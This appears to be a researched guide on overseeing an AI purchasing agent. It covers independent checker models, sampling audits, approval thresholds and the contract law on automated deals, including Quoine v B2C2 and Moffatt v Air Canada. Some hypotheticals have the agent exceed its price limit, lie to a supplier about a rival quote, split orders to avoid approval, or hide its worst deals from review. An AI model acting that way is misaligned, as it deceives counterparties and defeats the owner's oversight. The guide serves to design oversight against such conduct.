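Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that mixing models helps. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. In panels drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. A copy in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different personality, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

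The owner should therefore choose a checker from another company and give it the purchase ledger, both suppliers' quotes and the contract, but not the first agent's summary. The checker should work out the yearly quantity and cost before it sees the first agent's figures. The owner can then compare the two sets of numbers herself.

### What a sample of deals can show

Suppose the agent also handles the firm's smaller purchases and makes 200 a year. The owner can pay a specialist to examine some of them afterwards and use the result to judge the rest. If a share p of all the deals is bad, and the specialist examines n deals chosen at random and recognises every bad one, the chance of finding none is:

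(1 − p)^n

If 5% of all deals are bad, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no bad ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A clean sample would therefore be unlikely if the true error rate were 5% or more. After a clean sample of 60, the exact upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of deals sampled gives nearly the same answer, 5%.

The specialist may not recognise every bad deal, however. If she spots only half, the sample reveals errors at half their true rate:

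(1 − p ÷ 2)^60 = 0.05, so p = 9.7%

| Deals sampled, no errors found | Highest likely error rate if the reviewer spots all errors | If the reviewer spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

If the owner could recognise only one poor price in ten, and she reviewed 60 deals herself and found no problems, up to 49% of deals could still be poorly priced. She would learn almost nothing about prices from her audit, although it could work well for catching wrong quantities.

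The person in charge can estimate how many faults a specialist reviewer catches by mixing in deals with known faults, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If the reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but using it is better than assuming the reviewer catches everything.

The result also depends on how the owner chooses the sample. She should number all the deals and use a random number generator to pick the sample, because an agent that chooses which deals to show could leave out the worst ones. The list should include talks that ended without a deal, since the agent may have refused a good offer. She and the specialist also need to define an error in advance, for example a price more than 5% above what the specialist could have obtained. If the vendor replaces the model, the old sample no longer describes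 the agent.

An audit that finds one error is still useful. One bad deal in 60 raises the upper bound on the error rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. But the bound depends only on the number of errors. A $40 mistake on gloves counts as much as a $4,000 mistake on seals, so the owner shouldn't rely on a random sample to check her largest contracts.

### Choosing an approval arrangement

Suppose the 200 purchases come to $120,000 a year and ten of them cost more than $2,000 each. A specialist charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per deal. The owner has four main options, which she can combine:

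| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $2,000 | Wrong quantities and unneeded goods in large orders | Poor prices and everything below $2,000 | Ten reviews a year |
| Delay before commitment | Facts she can check elsewhere and changes in what she needs | Poor prices | Lost offers and later deliveries |
| Rival quotes | Prices well above what others charge | Bad contract terms and prices that all sellers inflate | About an hour, or $40, each |
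| Specialist on a sample of 60 | Poor prices, bad terms and weak searches | Individual errors outside the sample | $3,000 |

#### Approval threshold

With an approval threshold, the owner reviews ten purchases instead of 200, so she is more likely to read them. The program has to add up orders from the same supplier, or the agent could split a $3,000 purchase into two that need no approval. Some smaller purchases are also worth reviewing, such as the first order from a new supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

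*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends deliberate friction to keep reviewers attentive. For example, the owner's approval form could ask how many seals she expects before it shows the number in the contract. If she types 1,200 and then sees 2,400, she will notice the error even when she is tired.

#### Delay before commitment

Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose holding each deal for a set period and letting it go ahead unless the user vetoes it. They haven't tested this, and they warn that people who feel they must examine every deal lose the benefit of delegating. For a large contract, the owner should require her own confirmation before the deal goes ahead, because under the veto rule it could go through while she is away on a week's holiday.

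The delay has to come before the agent accepts the supplier's offer. Two days is enough time to compare the quantity with the ledger and phone the supplier about freight. Waiting does little harm unless the firm is about to run out of seals.

#### Rival quotes

A rival quote lets the owner compare two prices for the same thing, a comparison the Project Deal volunteers lacked. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that another quote saves 3%. On the $11,460 seal contract, the expected saving is $86, about twice the cost of the hour she spends getting the quote. On an average purchase of $600, it is only $4.50, so the quote isn't worth her time. With these figures, the expected saving equals the cost of getting the quote at a purchase of about $5,300.

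The quotes have to be on the same terms. She should get at least one herself, since a quote the agent found and summarised may contain the same mistake as its recommendation.

#### A paid specialist

A specialist's review of the 60 sampled deals costs 2.5% of a year's purchases. It pays for itself if the findings reduce the firm's spending by more than that, for example by exposing a category in which the agent always accepts the first offer. But the firm may not be able to recover money it has already lost on a bad deal in the sample.

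The specialist can review the ten largest purchases for only $500 before they are signed, while she can still change them. Even if the seal contract takes her a full hour, the $100 fee is worth paying if she lowers the price by just over eight cents a seal. She can also read the supplier's terms, although an unusual liability clause may need a lawyer.

The agent's settings may not include these options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only repeated approval requests or an AI reviewer that the user has little control over. The owner can still run most of the arrangement outside the agent, using her accounts, a calendar and the program that checks the agent's offers.

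For the ten large purchases, the owner can reasonably start by checking the quantities herself, imposing a short delay and having the specialist review each deal, and by getting a rival quote for any above about $5,300. The 190 small purchases can go through without individual approval if the program enforces their limits, and the specialist can check a sample after the first year. If the specialist finds several poor deals, the owner lowers the threshold or stops delegating that type of purchase. If there are none in a sample of 60, the owner can let the agent continue and have a smaller sample checked the following year, with a full-size sample whenever the vendor changes the model.

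## Who is bound by the deal, and how it can be undone

Suppose the pump-repair firm's agent negotiates with the supplier's agent over the weekend and agrees to buy 1,200 seals at $9.90 each, above the owner's limit of $9.75. The agreement probably still binds her, even though nobody at either firm has read it.

A contract usually needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by what each side communicated, whatever it privately meant. Someone who sets up a machine to make deals has already communicated a willingness to accept them. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 another English court applied similar reasoning to software that issued insurance policies. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, so they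 were bound even by policies they didn't know had been issued. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment on contracts between two computer programs, cites both cases.

### The American act and the UN model law

The rules on whether a contract exists predate AI agents, and the open questions are mostly about mistakes and agents that exceed their authority. Anthropic went too far when it wrote, after Project Deal, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", as Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* reports.

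The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model text that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. One state's version, Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, has three parts:

- Two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed.
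- An electronic agent and a person can also form one, as when the owner's agent deals with a sales clerk.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The Act treats the program as a tool, so what it sends counts as the act of the person using it. Its drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They also foresaw software that might act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

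Section 10 of the Act lets a person who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The person must give prompt notice, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This could protect a supplier's clerk who types $0.94 instead of $9.40, but it doesn't cover an error by the owner's own agent.

Another part of the section helps her more. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. She and the supplier could agree, for example, to repeat back the quantity of every order and compare it with the previous order. For all other errors, the Act relies on the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

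The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It expressly covers software that can give different outputs for the same input, as agents built on language models do. Under the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Even when the result is unexpected, Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

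Article 8 offers a narrow way out. The other party can't rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The drafters had in mind actions so unwelcome that the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. The parties can agree to exclude the rule. A country can also adopt the model law without article 8, which is optional because of concern that it might interfere with national law on mistakes.

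The model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries in December 2024, and the Commonwealth has drafted a law to help its members adopt this and other UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. It isn't clear which countries, if any, have enacted the UNCITRAL model law. If the owner's firm is American, she has to rely on her state's version of the 1999 Act and on ordinary contract law.

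### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, sold on it through software that set prices without human help. When the exchange had too few open orders to calculate a price from, the software used one that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had entered beforehand. That price was ten bitcoin for one ether, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

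In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, so the program stopped placing them. Two customers had traded with borrowed ether, and the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now Boonen's. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

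Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake makes a contract void if the mistake concerns a basic term and the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side only should have known of the mistake, provided that side behaved unconscionably. But no person on either side knew the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

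The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace the price to a human decision. They asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this finding and held that the trades were valid. It added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

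Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, disagreed and wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He found the answer obvious, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The judgment is good authority that two programs can form a contract and that an absurd price doesn't necessarily undo it. It doesn't settle whose knowledge matters when an agent composes its own offers. The vendor supplied the model and the owner wrote the instructions, but nobody typed $9.90 into her agent, and the same instructions might have produced $9.60 on another day. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could examine what the owner knew and intended when she wrote her instructions, or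 it could apply Mance's test, which doesn't depend on finding a programmer. This is less of a problem when a person at the supplier reads the offers, because the court can examine what that person knew.

The distinction between a term and a background fact could also matter to her. Suppose the double count from her purchase records had reached the contract, and her agent had ordered 2,400 seals. The contract would state the quantity the agent asked for, and her mistake would be about a background fact, the number of seals she needs. The Singapore Court of Appeal discusses an English case in which a company settled a claim for the wrong amount because it had misdated the unloading of a ship. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement still stood. American courts can be more lenient about a mistaken basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of it. A supplier that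 sold her 1,200 seals last year might have had reason to question the order.

### Moffatt v Air Canada: a chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a false statement by an airline's chatbot. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

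Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the company had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

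The records each side produced strongly affected the outcome. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them, and offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore rejected the contract defence and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight.

Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, so other judges don't have to follow it. The duty of care also came from a company's relationship with a consumer, and two businesses may not owe each other the same duty. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot's words had become a term of the contract, or whether a proper disclaimer would have protected the airline, so it's still unclear what happens when an agent offers a price and the other side accepts it. But a court probably won't accept the owner's claim that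 her agent is responsible for its own statements. The same reasoning would help her if the supplier's agent misinformed her about a delivery date.

### If the agent exceeds its limit

The agreement at $9.90 costs the owner $180 a year more than her limit, and she will probably bear that loss. She set the agent up to make and accept offers, so its acceptance counts as hers. The supplier didn't know her limit, which she had told the agent to keep secret, and $9.90 is less than she paid before, so the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem. Partly for that reason, Article 8 would probably not help her even where it applies. She also could have expected the agent to exceed her limit, since agents are known to go over their budgets.

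Her position is better if the supplier knew that the agent couldn't conclude deals. A company generally has to honour an agreement that its employee appeared to have authority to make, unless the other side knew the employee lacked that authority. It is unsettled how far these rules apply to software, which is not a legal person, and UNCITRAL does not change the law of agency. A written notice to the supplier should help whether or not the rules apply. An absurd price would also help, because a clerk who received an order at $99.00 a seal would have to realise that something had gone wrong.

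The most useful evidence is therefore what the supplier received before the deal, including the messages, earlier orders and any notice about the agent. The instruction sheet shows what the owner wanted, but the supplier never saw it.

### If the agent accepts a bad renewal clause

Suppose the agent accepts the $9.40 offer with the automatic renewal clause. If the list price is $10.00, the second year costs $720 more than the first. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by it, and under section 14 the same ordinary law governs the terms here. Renewal clauses are also common, so the owner can hardly argue that nobody could have expected one. She would probably bear this loss too.

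Her best argument is that the agent sent the firm's own order form and the supplier replied with different terms. In that case, American sales law may exclude from the contract an added clause that materially changes the deal. She loses that argument if the agent accepted the supplier's document unchanged. To show which happened, she needs every version of the documents, in order and timestamped.

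She would also have a stronger case if the supplier put the clause where only software would find it, such as in invisible text, since that suggests the supplier knew she didn't expect it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 can prevent the other side from relying on a single term. It is an open question how a court would treat a clause that the agent processed but the owner never saw.

The cheapest remedy may not need a lawyer. The clause lets her cancel up to 90 days before the contract ends, so she can send notice the day she discovers the clause. Cancelling this way won't fix the limit on the supplier's liability, which applies from the first delivery. She would have to renegotiate that limit or ask her insurer whether her policy covers the gap.

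### If the agent makes a false claim

Suppose the agent tells the supplier that the rival quoted $8.90, when the real quote was $9.50, and the supplier lowers its price from $9.55 to $9.20. If the supplier finds out, it might ask a court to cancel the contract, or claim the 35 cents a seal it gave up, or $420 over the year. The owner would probably be held responsible for the statement, as Air Canada was, and she would bear any loss.

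The supplier would still have to prove that it reasonably relied on the claim. A court may expect an experienced seller to be cautious when a buyer mentions a better offer. Fraud is a more serious accusation, but it usually requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The law is unsettled on how that requirement applies to a sentence no person wrote.

The owner's instruction to make no false statements is good evidence that she didn't intend to deceive anyone. But the judges in *Quoine* also considered what the person running a program learned before the contract was made. If she reads the false claim in the log on Tuesday and confirms the deal on Wednesday, the instruction will not protect her. She should correct the claim first, even if she loses the lower price. The log and a record of when she read it would be the main evidence.

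In California she can't defend herself by arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. A state law in force since January 2026 bars that argument for any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. She can still use other defences, such as showing that the statement didn't cause the supplier's loss. The law fits a claim over a false statement better than a demand for payment under a contract, where the supplier might not allege that the AI caused any harm.

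### Claims against the vendor

Whether the owner can recover her loss from the agent's vendor depends largely on her contract with it, because UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law. Standard software terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over a recent period.

In an invented example, she pays $30 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, so she can recover at most $360 even if she proves that the vendor broke the contract. That would cover the $180 overrun, but not $11,460 for 1,200 surplus seals at $9.55 each. California's law also stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it probably doesn't remove a valid cap. Before she relies on the agent, she should check whether the vendor promises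 to enforce her limits, how long it keeps the logs and whether it must tell her when it changes the model.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for companies whose systems make contracts with trading partners. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved the May 2026 version. In 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Such texts have no legal force until lawmakers enact them or the parties put them in a contract. The owner can already agree on simple terms of her own.

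### What to do before and after a bad deal

1. **Tell the supplier what the agent may do.** Before the first offer, the owner can email a person at the supplier: "Our purchasing agent can discuss terms but cannot commit us. An order binds us only when I confirm it from this address." She should ask for a reply and have the agent repeat the notice in its first message. This reveals nothing about her price limit.

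2. **Make every agreement provisional until she confirms it.** The supplier can usually withdraw during that time as well, so she should agree on a short period, such as two working days. She also has to follow her own rule. If she accepts and pays for several orders that she never confirmed, the supplier can argue that her confirmation no longer matters. Any right to cancel after an obvious error belongs in the contract itself. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that none of its terms allowed it to cancel these trades on its own.

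3. **Keep the logs.** She should save the instruction sheet, every message and document with its time, and the results of the program's checks, and keep a copy outside the vendor's system. Somebody should also read the agent's mailbox every day. Under the American act, a message can count as received once it reaches an address the firm uses for that purpose, even if no person knows it is there.

4. **Object at once.** On the day she finds the error, she should write to a person at the supplier, explain what went wrong and state that she didn't intend to agree to it. If surplus seals have arrived, she should ask how to return them and not fit any, since using them could look like acceptance. She should not simply cancel the order or refuse to pay. Quoine got into trouble by reversing the trades itself.

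5. **Then get legal advice, if the amount justifies it.** For a $180 overrun, a phone call to the supplier makes more sense than a lawyer, and a supplier that wants next year's order may agree to correct the price. An unwanted $11,460 of seals is worth a consultation. The lawyer will need the contract, the notice, the log and her objection. If her agent has added precedents, she should first check that they exist.
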